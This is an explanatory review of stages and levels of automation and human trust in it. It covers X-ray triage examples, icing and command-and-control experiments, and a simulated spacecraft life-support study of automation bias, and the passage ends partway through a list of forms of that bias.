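# Stages and levels of automation: are later stages trusted more?

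## The stages and levels of automation, and how trust is measured

Automation is the use of machines to do work, much of it mental, that people would otherwise do. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A program that puts urgent e-mails at the top of an inbox does one of these jobs, and an autopilot that holds a plane on course does another. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call these jobs stages of automation. They ask, among other things, whether people trust a machine more or less as its job moves from handling information towards deciding and acting.

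People have trusted automation both too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See, who cite both cases, use the field's usual terms, calling the crew's inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the operators' rejection of capable equipment "disuse".

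### Ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is such a vehicle, with sensors and mechanical arms. Its operator need not steer every movement. He can give the computer a short job, such as turning a nut off a bolt, watch it work, and take the controls back if something goes wrong. How much to hand over is then a matter of degree, and Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten. In the condensed form that later authors usually print, they run roughly as follows:

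1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
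9. The computer acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone and takes no account of the person.

Each step up the scale reduces the person's role, but not always in the same way. At level 5 the computer starts carrying out the action, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told. The numbers therefore give only an order, since there is no reason to think the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Almost the whole list also concerns choosing and acting, so a program that finds a shadow on an X-ray but offers no advice about it has no obvious place there.

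### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, accommodated such programs by dividing the work into four stages and grading each one separately. The stages are based on how psychologists describe human information processing: a person takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do, and does it. In automation, these become information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A machine can take over any stage to any extent, so a design has four levels of automation instead of the single number the older scale gave it. The two information stages are the early stages, and decision and action are the later ones.

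Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model for designers deciding which functions to automate and how far. They assumed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. Designers therefore have to evaluate how a design affects the operator's workload, understanding of the situation, vigilance and skill, as well as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

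Suppose a hospital buys software for chest X-rays, and a radiologist has sixty films waiting. At the acquisition stage the software sorts the queue and puts the films most likely to show disease on top. She still reads all sixty, and the software has told her nothing about any particular lung beyond its place in the line. If the sorting is wrong, a patient with a tumour waits until the afternoon. (To sort by urgency the program must already have analysed the films internally. What fixes the stage is the product that reaches the person.)

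At the analysis stage, the software draws a circle on one film and prints beside it "nodule, 30% probability of cancer". A nodule is a small round spot in the lung, often harmless. The radiologist can look inside the circle and judge whether anything is there. She must also decide what to do about a 30% probability, because the software does not recommend a next step.

At the decision stage it recommends a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample with a needle. To get from a probability to a recommendation the program needs a threshold, and the threshold contains a judgement of value. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *B* the benefit of a biopsy to a patient who has cancer and *H* the harm of a needless one to a patient who does not. A biopsy is worth recommending when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is to say when

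*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and a nodule at 30% leads to a biopsy. For a frail patient, the benefit may be only twice the harm. The threshold then rises to about 33%, and the same nodule does not lead to a biopsy, although the software reads the film equally well in both cases.

At the action stage, the software writes and files the report, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray treats the patient based on it. The radiologist's involvement depends on the level. The software may hold each report until she signs it (level 5 on the older list), send it after ten minutes unless she objects (level 6), or send it and notify her afterwards (level 7).

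Levels vary within the early stages too, although the ten descriptions fit them badly. At a low level, a sorting program shows the radiologist every film in a suggested order. At a high level, it removes the films it rates as normal from the queue, and nobody reads them. This is still acquisition, the earliest stage, but it can do harm, because a missed tumour in a hidden film is harder to catch than a mistaken recommendation that the radiologist can see.

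To compare whole systems, researchers usually combine stage and level into the degree of automation. The degree rises when a system takes over a later stage or more of a stage in which it already works. An aid that marks nodules and recommends a biopsy has a higher degree than one that only marks them, and one that also files the report has a higher degree still. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues used this ordering to pool results from many experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), and Wickens treats it as a model of trade-offs in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). Researchers dispute whether degree predicts how people perform, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models built on human information processing describe operators in complex systems.

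Degree of automation also can't rank every pair of designs. For example, its definition doesn't rank the program that hides normal films against one that shows every film and adds a mild suggestion to some of them, because the first does more at an early stage while the second reaches a later one. The measure works best when one design contains everything in the other and adds to it.

### Does control fall as automation rises?

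In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea behind the ten levels. He argues that a single scale from human control to computer automation forces designers to give up one to get the other. He proposes two independent axes, so that automation and human control can each be low or high. One of his examples is surgical robots, which automate a good deal and also give the surgeon finer control over incisions in hard-to-reach places. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for both high automation and high control.

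He does not want that everywhere. An airbag or a pacemaker must act before any person could, so it should have high automation and low human control. Bicycle riding and piano playing should have low automation and high human control, because people do them for their own sake. He also describes dangerous extremes of both automation and human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX gave it an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, left the system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control also kills people, so interlocks stop pilots from reversing a jet engine's thrust in flight.

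Shneiderman grants that the four stages refine the ten levels, but he thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered a basis for deciding what to automate and to what extent, which suggests they did not think everything should be automated. Shneiderman also reports that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels.

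The four-stage model meets part of the objection. A hospital can automate the analysis of X-rays almost completely and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. This increases total automation without reducing the doctor's authority over the decision. Such a design is hard to describe on a single scale.

Within any one stage, however, more automation still means less human control. For decision automation this is true by definition, because levels 5 to 10 rank systems by how little say the person keeps. The model has no level for software that drafts an entire report but lets the radiologist adjust its threshold, inspect the evidence for each finding and rewrite whatever she likes. Its level could be called high, because the software does most of the work, or low, because no report leaves the department without her approval. Shneiderman is right that automation and human control are separate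 quantities. Trust researchers who raise the level of automation should therefore specify whether the machine did more, the person could do less, or both.

### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See found that researchers variously define trust as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the behaviour that results. They define it themselves as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because the radiologist would have no need for trust if she could verify every output without effort, or if nothing depended on the outcome.

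Lee and See define trust as an attitude because they draw on Ajzen and Fishbein's work in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The radiologist believes that the software finds most nodules, so she trusts it and intends to look closely only at the films it marks. But she may read everything anyway on a quiet night, or follow a program she dislikes when she is busy. Lee and See list workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill among the factors that come between trust and reliance, and they add that an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on. Defining trust as behaviour would hide the influence of these other factors.

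Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation. Performance is how reliable and competent the automation is, now and in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. A radiologist may trust X-ray software because it has found nodules she had missed, because she understands which features of an image it weighs, or because its makers designed it for this kind of patient. People also infer one basis from another, for example when they judge how well a system probably performs from what its designer intended. Studies of trust between people suggest that trust is fairly stable when it has several bases and breaks easily when it has only one.

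The stage of automation plausibly affects which of these bases for trust a person has. When software circles a spot on a film, the radiologist can judge its performance immediately by looking there. When it recommends a biopsy, she has to wait days for the laboratory result, and when it advises against one, she may not learn for years whether it was right. Until then, she has to base her trust on process and purpose.

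Lee and See argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than high trust, and they assess it by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Trust above that capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust varies with differences in capability. If one program is right 95% of the time and another 70%, a person who rates her trust in them 4.1 and 3.9 out of 5 has ranked them correctly, but her trust barely reflects the difference. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part of a system separately, and with high temporal specificity, her trust follows changes from moment to moment.

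Functional specificity matters when comparing stages. A radiologist may fully trust the circles a program draws on a scan but have very little trust in its biopsy advice. If researchers use a questionnaire to ask her only how much she trusts "the system", her single rating won't show this difference between stages.

### From ratings to reliance

Most studies measure trust by questionnaire. Participants use the automation for a while and then rate statements about its reliability or competence, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance has to be measured from behaviour, such as whether the person followed the advice, switched the automation on, or left it running without checking. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about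 automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures and those with low scores caught 18.7%, the opposite of what the scores would suggest.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's stated trust with their reliance on an AI system. In the experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. Each saw the records of 15 students and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out, with a prediction presented as coming from an AI system to help. The researchers had prepared the predictions in advance and made 4 of the 15 wrong. Participants agreed with about 73% of the predictions and afterwards rated their trust at 3.22 out of 5 on average. The correlation between a person's trust rating and rate of agreement was 0.25, so differences in stated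 trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported lower trust, but they relied on the predictions as much as everyone else.

The stakes were imaginary and participants didn't learn during the task whether a prediction had been right, so the exact figure may not hold in a hospital. But the result is consistent with earlier warnings that ratings and reliance measure different things.

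Agreement is itself a crude measure, because it lumps good advice with bad. Over-reliance and under-reliance separate them:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance = correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice

In a hypothetical example, an aid recommends a biopsy or no biopsy for each of 100 X-rays and is right on 80 of them. The figures for the three readers below are invented.

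| Reader | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 5% | 82% |
| Ben | 72 | 4 | 76% | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| Clara | 60 | 16 | 76% | 80% | 25% | 64% |

Ben and Clara agree with the aid equally often, but Ben rejects most of its mistakes and is more accurate than the aid alone, while Clara rejects some good advice and accepts some bad advice. Anna agrees most often and scores only two points higher than someone who followed the aid blindly. If a study reported only agreement, Anna would rank as the most trusting, and Ben and Clara would rank equally.

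Even these rates overstate the aid's influence, since a reader can arrive at the same wrong answer unaided. If Anna would have made the same mistake herself on 6 of the 14 films where she followed wrong advice, the aid can have misled her on at most 8. To measure the aid's influence, an experimenter must ask for an answer before showing the advice and then count how often the person changes it, which is called the switch rate. Spillner and colleagues did this with about half of their participants, who changed their answers in roughly 35% of the cases where the prediction contradicted them. Asking first also changed the behavior being measured. Participants who answered first followed wrong predictions more often than those who saw the prediction at once, although some earlier work had suggested the opposite.

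Over-reliance is also hard to measure precisely when the automation makes few errors. Each participant in that experiment saw only four wrong predictions, so a person's over-reliance could take only five values, from following none of them to following all four. Researchers who want many errors must either run long sessions or make the automation implausibly bad.

All of these measures require advice that a person can accept or reject, so they fit the decision stage best. When software only sorts the queue, a radiologist relies on it by reading in the order given and perhaps stopping early. When it marks nodules, she relies on it by searching less outside the marked areas, and when it files reports by itself, she relies on it by opening fewer of them. Comparing reliance across stages therefore requires a common measure, and the most natural one is the final decision on the patient.

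### A later stage is not a better machine

Each of the four stages describes a job the machine can do, while capability describes how well it does that job. The biopsy threshold, for example, is a single line of code that turns the probability into a recommendation without making the software any better at assessing lungs. A program that files reports can therefore be less capable than one that only draws circles. Authority is a separate matter, concerning whose choice takes effect when the person and the machine disagree. A level also doesn't settle who is accountable for the outcome, a criticism that the engineer David Kaber makes in a paper covered by EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

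In practice, moving to a later stage changes several things at once. A recommendation may be more useful than a circle, because it saves the radiologist a step. An automatic report has more authority, because it takes effect without her. Its errors are more serious, because they reach the patient's file before anyone has looked. It is also harder to check than a circle, because it combines the image with a history, a probability and a threshold that she may not be able to see. If she trusts the reporting program less, any of these changes could be the reason. But she might trust it more if she makes the inference from purpose to performance that Lee and See describe, and supposes that nobody would let software file reports unless it were very good.

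Differences in reliability make the confusion worse, and the arithmetic is simple. With reliability *r*, over-reliance *O* and under-reliance *U*,

agreement = *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)*O*.

For Ben, with *r* at 0.80, this gives the 76% in the table. If the aid were right 95% of the time and his habits stayed the same, his agreement would rise to 86.5%. An experimenter who compared an early-stage aid at 80% with a later-stage aid at 95% would see reliance go up and might attribute the increase to the stage, even though Ben treated correct and incorrect advice the same way as before.

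A fair test therefore holds reliability constant. The cleanest way is to give both groups the same films and have the aid fail on the same ones. This is difficult when one group sees probabilities, because a figure of 30% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. The experimenter has to either set a cut-off and count everything above it as a positive finding, or compare the stated probabilities with the outcomes over many cases. The later-stage group should also keep the circles when it receives the recommendation, because otherwise lower trust might reflect the loss of information rather than the added advice. Both groups also need the same statement of the aid's accuracy, or the same practice with feedback, because participants left to guess the accuracy may guess differently for different stages.

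Even when automation is equally reliable at each stage, its authority, the consequences of its errors and the ease of checking its work still vary with the stage. An experimenter can separate these factors from the stage only by varying them independently. For example, the same software could write the same reports for two groups, with one group approving each report before it goes out and the other seeing it afterwards.

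## Information against recommendations in cockpit and military tasks

When an air-defence operator faces an unknown aircraft, a computer aid at the analysis stage shows what the aircraft probably is, while an aid at the decision stage recommends what to do about it. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in *Status or Recommendation*, an early experiment on aircraft identification. Both aids helped people when they were right, but when they were wrong, people given a recommendation did worse than people given only information.

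Two later experiments made the same comparison, one with pilots flying in icing conditions and the other with people directing fire in a simulated battle. Both had similar results.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but the crew may not notice until the aircraft stalls because ice and airspeed together leave a wing or the tail unable to produce the force it should. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme for a system that would estimate the effect of ice from the aircraft's own motion. One reason for the programme was a 1994 crash near Roselawn, Indiana. The flight recorder logged 96 measurements, which helped investigators find the cause, but the crew had no access to them during the flight.

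The programme also surveyed pilots at regional airlines, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tail, and at night they may see very little ice anywhere. An aid that locates the ice would help in these conditions, but pilots would have trouble checking its output because they could not easily see the ice themselves.

The location matters because the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. When the tail stalls, the nose is already dropping, so the pilot has to pull back on the controls and usually raise the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other will probably make the stall worse.

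Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays for handling in-flight icing on 27 commercial pilots, split into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The simulator moved, so pilots could feel the airframe or the controls shake as they would in real icing. The aids were right 70% of the time. The experimenters also varied whether the icing condition was familiar, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

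Accurate output from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate output from either made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially when it came from the command display. The drop in performance was also large when the icing condition was unfamiliar, presumably because pilots then had less knowledge of their own to check the display against.

Bragg and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sarter, give stall rates from the experiment. They put the rate at 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate output and 89% with inaccurate output. The figures do not separate the two displays, so they show how much harm wrong output did but not how much of it was due to recommendations. They do allow a rough check on whether the aids were worth having. If the aids' 70% reliability also held for the approaches behind these rates, the overall stall rate with an aid was

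0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%,

which is higher than the 30% without one. By the same arithmetic, an aid would need to be right about 83% of the time before it prevented more stalls than it caused. The groups were too small for that threshold to be exact, but a 70% aid seems to have done these pilots more harm than good.

Pilots often followed the aid's wrong advice even though the motion they felt contradicted it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), who review the experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute the harm mainly to these commission errors. People also make such errors when an aid misdiagnoses a fault in a control room.

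Published accounts differ on what the command display showed. Manzey and colleagues write that it showed the icing condition and a recommended response. Bragg and colleagues write that the status group saw the location of the ice and the command group saw the appropriate response. The second account is probably more reliable, since Sarter helped to write it. If it is right, the command group had a recommendation but no diagnosis, and the missing diagnosis may explain part of the harm. A pilot who sees "tail" on a display while the whole airframe shakes can notice the conflict directly, but one who sees only an instruction to pull back must first work out which diagnosis it implies.

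### Choosing which unit should fire

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared one information aid with three decision aids. Eighteen participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. The information aid gave relevant facts, such as distances, for participants to compare. The lowest-level decision aid listed the possible pairings, the middle one offered a short list, and the highest recommended a single pairing. Participants always made the final choice. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

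Participants decided faster with reliable automation than without it. Manzey and colleagues report that every kind of aid improved performance when its advice was accurate, but that inaccurate advice made decisions less accurate than unaided ones. Accuracy fell most with the aid that recommended a single pairing. The harm therefore seems to depend on the level of automation within the decision stage as well as on the stage itself. Someone with a short list still has to compare a few options and may notice that the first one looks odd.

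When the aids were 80% reliable, wrong output reduced participants' accuracy more with each of the decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, it reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid, and the advantage of the information aid was less clear. One plausible explanation for the result at 80% is that participants checked recommendations less when these were usually right. If so, a more reliable decision aid makes fewer errors, but people are more likely to miss the ones that remain. The study had eighteen participants, though, so the difference between the conditions could easily be less regular than this explanation suggests.

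### Why a wrong recommendation does more harm

The most commonly proposed explanation is that information leaves the person to form the decision. If a status display wrongly shows ice on the tail, the pilot still has to recall what tail ice does to an aircraft and choose a recovery. While doing so, she may realise that the shaking she feels is typical of ice on the wing. A command display is meant to save her these steps, but without them she loses those chances to catch the mistake.

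*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) draws a similar contrast for pilots who may have to divert to another airport. Pilots usually start with the facts of the situation, look for airports within reach, weigh the advantages and risks of each, and then choose. A system that starts by recommending an airport makes them reason backward, from the proposed answer to the evidence for it. The alternative is continuous support, which also runs during normal flight and helps with each step in order. It can still recommend an airport at the end, after the pilot has looked at the options.

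A pilot who reasons backward from a recommended airport could still be careful and search hard for reasons to reject it. But she would have to choose to make that effort under time pressure, whereas a pilot who has only information must do some thinking before she can act.

Information may seem safer than recommendations in an experiment partly because fewer of its errors lead to a wrong choice, regardless of how people think. A wrong recommendation is always for a wrong action, but wrong information can still lead to the right one. For example, if an aid overstates the distance to a friendly unit by a kilometre, that unit may still appear closest to the target, and a participant who believes the aid completely will choose correctly.

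This should have been less of a problem in the icing experiment, where a wrong location usually implies a wrong recovery. But the status display also left pilots little to decide, because once a trained pilot believes the ice is on the tail, the procedure largely follows. That may be why wrong information was also so harmful there. People given an aid labeled "information" may not think independently, especially when the information points to a single action.

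Evidence on attention further complicates the explanation. Manzey and colleagues distinguish people who follow an aid without looking for other evidence from people who have contrary evidence and discount it. Having to form a decision should mainly help the first group, because it gives them a reason to gather evidence. The pilots in the simulator didn't have to look for evidence, because the shaking reached them anyway. Some may have been too busy to notice it, and others may have noticed it and still believed the display, but stall rates alone cannot show which happened.

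Suppose one group of pilots saw a command display along with the diagnosis it was based on, and another group saw only the diagnosis. If the first group still made more errors, the reason could not be that they lacked the diagnosis or that mistakes in the information were harmless.

### When the recommending aid is better

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless a decision aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable. This seems too strict as a general rule. A recommendation may do more harm than information when it is wrong and more good when it is right, so the better choice depends on how often it is right.

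Suppose that people decide correctly in 90% of cases when an information aid is right and in 75% when it is wrong. With a recommending aid, they decide correctly in 98% of cases when it is right and in 50% when it is wrong. (All these numbers are invented.) If each aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the shares of correct decisions are

- information aid = 0.90*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*)
- recommending aid = 0.98*r* + 0.50(1 − *r*)

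Compared with information, a recommendation gains 8 percentage points when the aid is right and loses 25 when it is wrong. It therefore gives more correct decisions when 8*r* is greater than 25(1 − *r*), which is to say when

*r* > 25 / (8 + 25) ≈ 76%.

The formula has the same shape as the biopsy threshold, with the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Reliability of both aids | Correct decisions with information | Correct decisions with a recommendation |
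|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 93.2% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

A designer also has to ask whether either aid is better than none. If people without an aid decide correctly 80% of the time, the information aid improves on that once it is right in more than a third of cases, while the recommending aid has to be right in more than 62.5%. Between 62.5% and 76%, the recommending aid would beat unaided work but be worse than the information aid, and a trial that compared it only with unaided work would not show this.

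The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some are much worse than others. If mistakes made when the aid is wrong do twice as much harm as those made when it is right, the loss of 25 counts as 50, and the threshold rises to 50/58, or about 86%. Time pressure can lower the threshold. Suppose an emergency leaves users of the information aid too little time to work out a response, so that they decide correctly in only 80% of cases when the aid is right and 65% when it is wrong. If users of the recommending aid do as well as before, the recommendation now gains 18 points when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong, and the threshold falls to about 45%.

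These two adjustments match the advice of Bragg and colleagues, who suggest that a command display may be preferable when pilots must respond at once, as in a stall, even if the recommended action is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when pilots have more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But urgency and severe consequences often occur together. A stall close to the ground leaves little time to think and is likely to kill people if the pilot responds wrongly. The advice doesn't settle which display to use in such a case, and a designer would need to know the actual error rates and how much harm each error would cause to decide.

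The calculation also assumes that an aid's reliability doesn't affect how people respond to its right and wrong advice. The results of Rovira and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. If people using an 80% reliable aid became less watchful, and decided correctly in only 40% of the cases where its recommendation was wrong, they would make the right decision 86.4% of the time, compared with 87.0% with the information aid. The threshold would rise from 76% to about 81%, so the 80% reliable aid would no longer meet it.

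### How much trust each aid deserves

Equally reliable aids can deserve different amounts of trust. In the invented example, an information aid that is right 70% of the time deserves more trust than an equally reliable recommending aid because people make better decisions with it, but the recommending aid deserves more trust when both are right 90% of the time. The trust an aid deserves therefore depends on its reliability as well as its stage, so users need to know how reliable it is to calibrate their trust. The icing system's planned interface included a continuously updated display of the system's estimated reliability, and Bragg and colleagues listed help with trust calibration among their next research tasks.

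How much trust an aid deserves also depends on its user. If each case offers only a right and a wrong action, the figures for the recommending aid imply that people reject 2% of its correct advice and follow 50% of its wrong advice. A more watchful user who still rejected 2% of the correct advice but followed only 25% of the wrong advice would do at least as well with recommendations as with information at any reliability, and better even at 60%. The 76% threshold is therefore specific to a particular group of people using a particular aid.

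Trusting an aid overall does not justify following it every time. A pilot may reasonably prefer to fly with a command display that is right in 95% of cases. But if it recommends a tail-stall recovery while the shaking suggests a wing stall, she has evidence about this case that the 95% figure does not reflect, and she should give that evidence some weight.

It is harder to say whether people's actual trust follows this pattern. Rovira and colleagues had participants rate their trust and measured the accuracy and speed of their decisions, but the paper's abstract gives no result for trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports that trust in that experiment was higher for automation with a lower degree of autonomy, but gives no ratings and does not specify which aids differed. It uses "autonomy" to mean how far automation can decide and act independently of the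 user, so the difference could be between information and recommendations or among the levels of decision aid. This second-hand account indicates the direction of the difference but not its size.

Du and colleagues also cite Verberne and colleagues' explanation that users trust higher levels of automation less because they feel out of the loop. This explanation fits the experiment poorly, since participants made every final choice themselves. They may instead have trusted recommendations less because they had seen them fail. A failed recommendation is easy to remember as the aid's mistake, while a person who misreads a table of distances may blame herself.

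If Du and colleagues have the direction right, and it applies to information against recommendations, stated trust and behaviour diverged in this experiment. Participants rated their trust in the information-only aid higher, but wrong output harmed their decisions most when it came from the aid that recommended a single pairing. This may be because someone with seconds to choose a target can distrust recommendations in general and still have no better basis for the decision.

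## Control rooms: a simulated spacecraft and railway signalling

Operators in many control rooms mostly watch automated equipment and step in when something fails. An aid can tell them what has failed, list what to do about it, or do it for them. Manzey and colleagues compared all three in a simulated control room. Their first experiment comes close to the test that the icing study lacked, because every aid displayed the same diagnosis and the later-stage aids only added to it.

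### Three aids with the same diagnosis

The simulation represented a space capsule's life-support system, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then came on, and the operator had to identify which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, during which the operator had to steady the affected system by hand. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on. Operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could never give a fault their full attention.

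Fifty-six engineering students took part, 14 in each of four groups. One group worked by hand throughout. A second had a diagnosing aid, which named the fault and left the rest to the participant. A third had a recommending aid, which also listed the necessary actions. The fourth had an executing aid, which showed the diagnosis and the necessary actions, and carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The executing aid is at level 5 on the older ten-level list.

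Before the experiment, the students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all of them passed a test on it. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. Participants could confirm the simplest faults with two readings and the moderately difficult ones with three or four. To confirm the hardest, they had to open two readings and make two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. The software logged every click, so the experimenters knew which readings each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

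The experiment ran for five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in the three blocks between. Each block contained six faults, matched across blocks for type and difficulty, and the aids diagnosed all of these correctly. The fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which every aid diagnosed wrongly. Each aid was therefore right on 18 of 19 faults, or about 95%, and all of them failed on the same fault, which made the comparison between stages fair.

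### What the executing aid changed

| Aid | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Recommending | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Executing | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

All the aids helped while they were right. The aided groups had correctly identified 81% to 86% of faults by hand. With an aid they identified nearly all of them, while the unaided group averaged 91% in the same blocks. Participants with the executing aid also reported the largest drop in workload. They kept the oxygen within range for longer, which is unsurprising because their aid steadied it for them.

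The faster repair orders from users of the executing aid are harder to explain, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these users accepted the diagnosis more quickly and checked it less. The click records support this only in part. On average, participants opened or carried out 93.5% of the checks needed to confirm a diagnosis, with no reliable difference between the aids. The three groups checked simple and moderately difficult faults equally thoroughly. Users of the executing aid checked less only on the hardest faults, where they mostly skipped the adjustments to the system. They had stopped adjusting anything by hand during repairs, and the habit seems to have carried over to their checking. Some of the eight seconds they saved probably also came from not having to pick a repair from a menu. The shorter time is therefore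 weak evidence that they relied on the diagnosis more.

All three groups sensibly cut back their checking as the blocks went by, dropping readings that were useful but not essential and still opening those that could be decisive.

When the aids were withdrawn in the fifth block, all three groups could still diagnose faults, and did so faster than at the start. The groups that had kept steadying the system by hand had also improved at that. The group with the executing aid had not, and was slightly worse at it than in the first block. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, but it makes sense that people did not improve at the one job they had stopped doing. They had used the aid for only two hours, so operators who use one for years could lose more of the skill.

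### The wrong diagnosis

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misidentified the same fault, so most of these errors came from the aid rather than the difficulty of the fault. The three aids did not differ significantly. If anything, the fewest people followed the wrong diagnosis with the executing aid, whereas Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, had found the most harm where automation went furthest.

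If a recommendation harms people by making them stop thinking about the diagnosis, the recommending aid should have misled more people than the diagnosing aid, even though it also displayed the diagnosis. There was no sign that it did, since the two groups differed by only one person. This fits the idea, left open by the icing experiment, that part of the harm from the command display there came from leaving out the diagnosis.

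However, the groups were far too small to show which aid is more dangerous. Seven errors in one group of 14 and five in another make a difference of about 14 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −22 to 51 points. The recommending aid could therefore be much more dangerous than the executing one, or somewhat safer. Each person also met only one wrong diagnosis, so a momentary lapse or a lucky glance could decide that person's result.

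The way errors were counted is a second reason to be careful. The experimenters recorded an error when someone ordered the repair that matched the wrong diagnosis. Once a trained participant believed that a particular valve was leaking, the choice of repair more or less followed, whichever aid he had. The later-stage aids added help with keeping the oxygen steady in the meantime. The stages therefore differed mostly in work that the error measure did not cover, so similar error rates are roughly what one would expect.

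The experiment's listed measures do not include a trust rating either. Its clicks and timings are evidence about reliance at different stages, but using them to conclude that people trust an executing aid more or less than a diagnosing one would be guesswork.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not checked it. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

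While the aid was right, the people who later caught its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When it gave the wrong diagnosis, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The people who missed it seem to have checked the readings as a routine, without taking in what they showed.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 other engineering students, all of whom used the executing aid. At the end of each session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as the participant accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the participant had opened and what they had shown. Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped part of the check. Four had opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three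 of them said that nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower. The remaining person knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

From these cases Manzey and colleagues distinguish three forms of automation bias:

- **Incomplete checking.** The person accepts the output without gathering all the evidence that could contradict it.
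- **Discounting.** The person has the contrary evidence, understands it, and gives the automation more weight.
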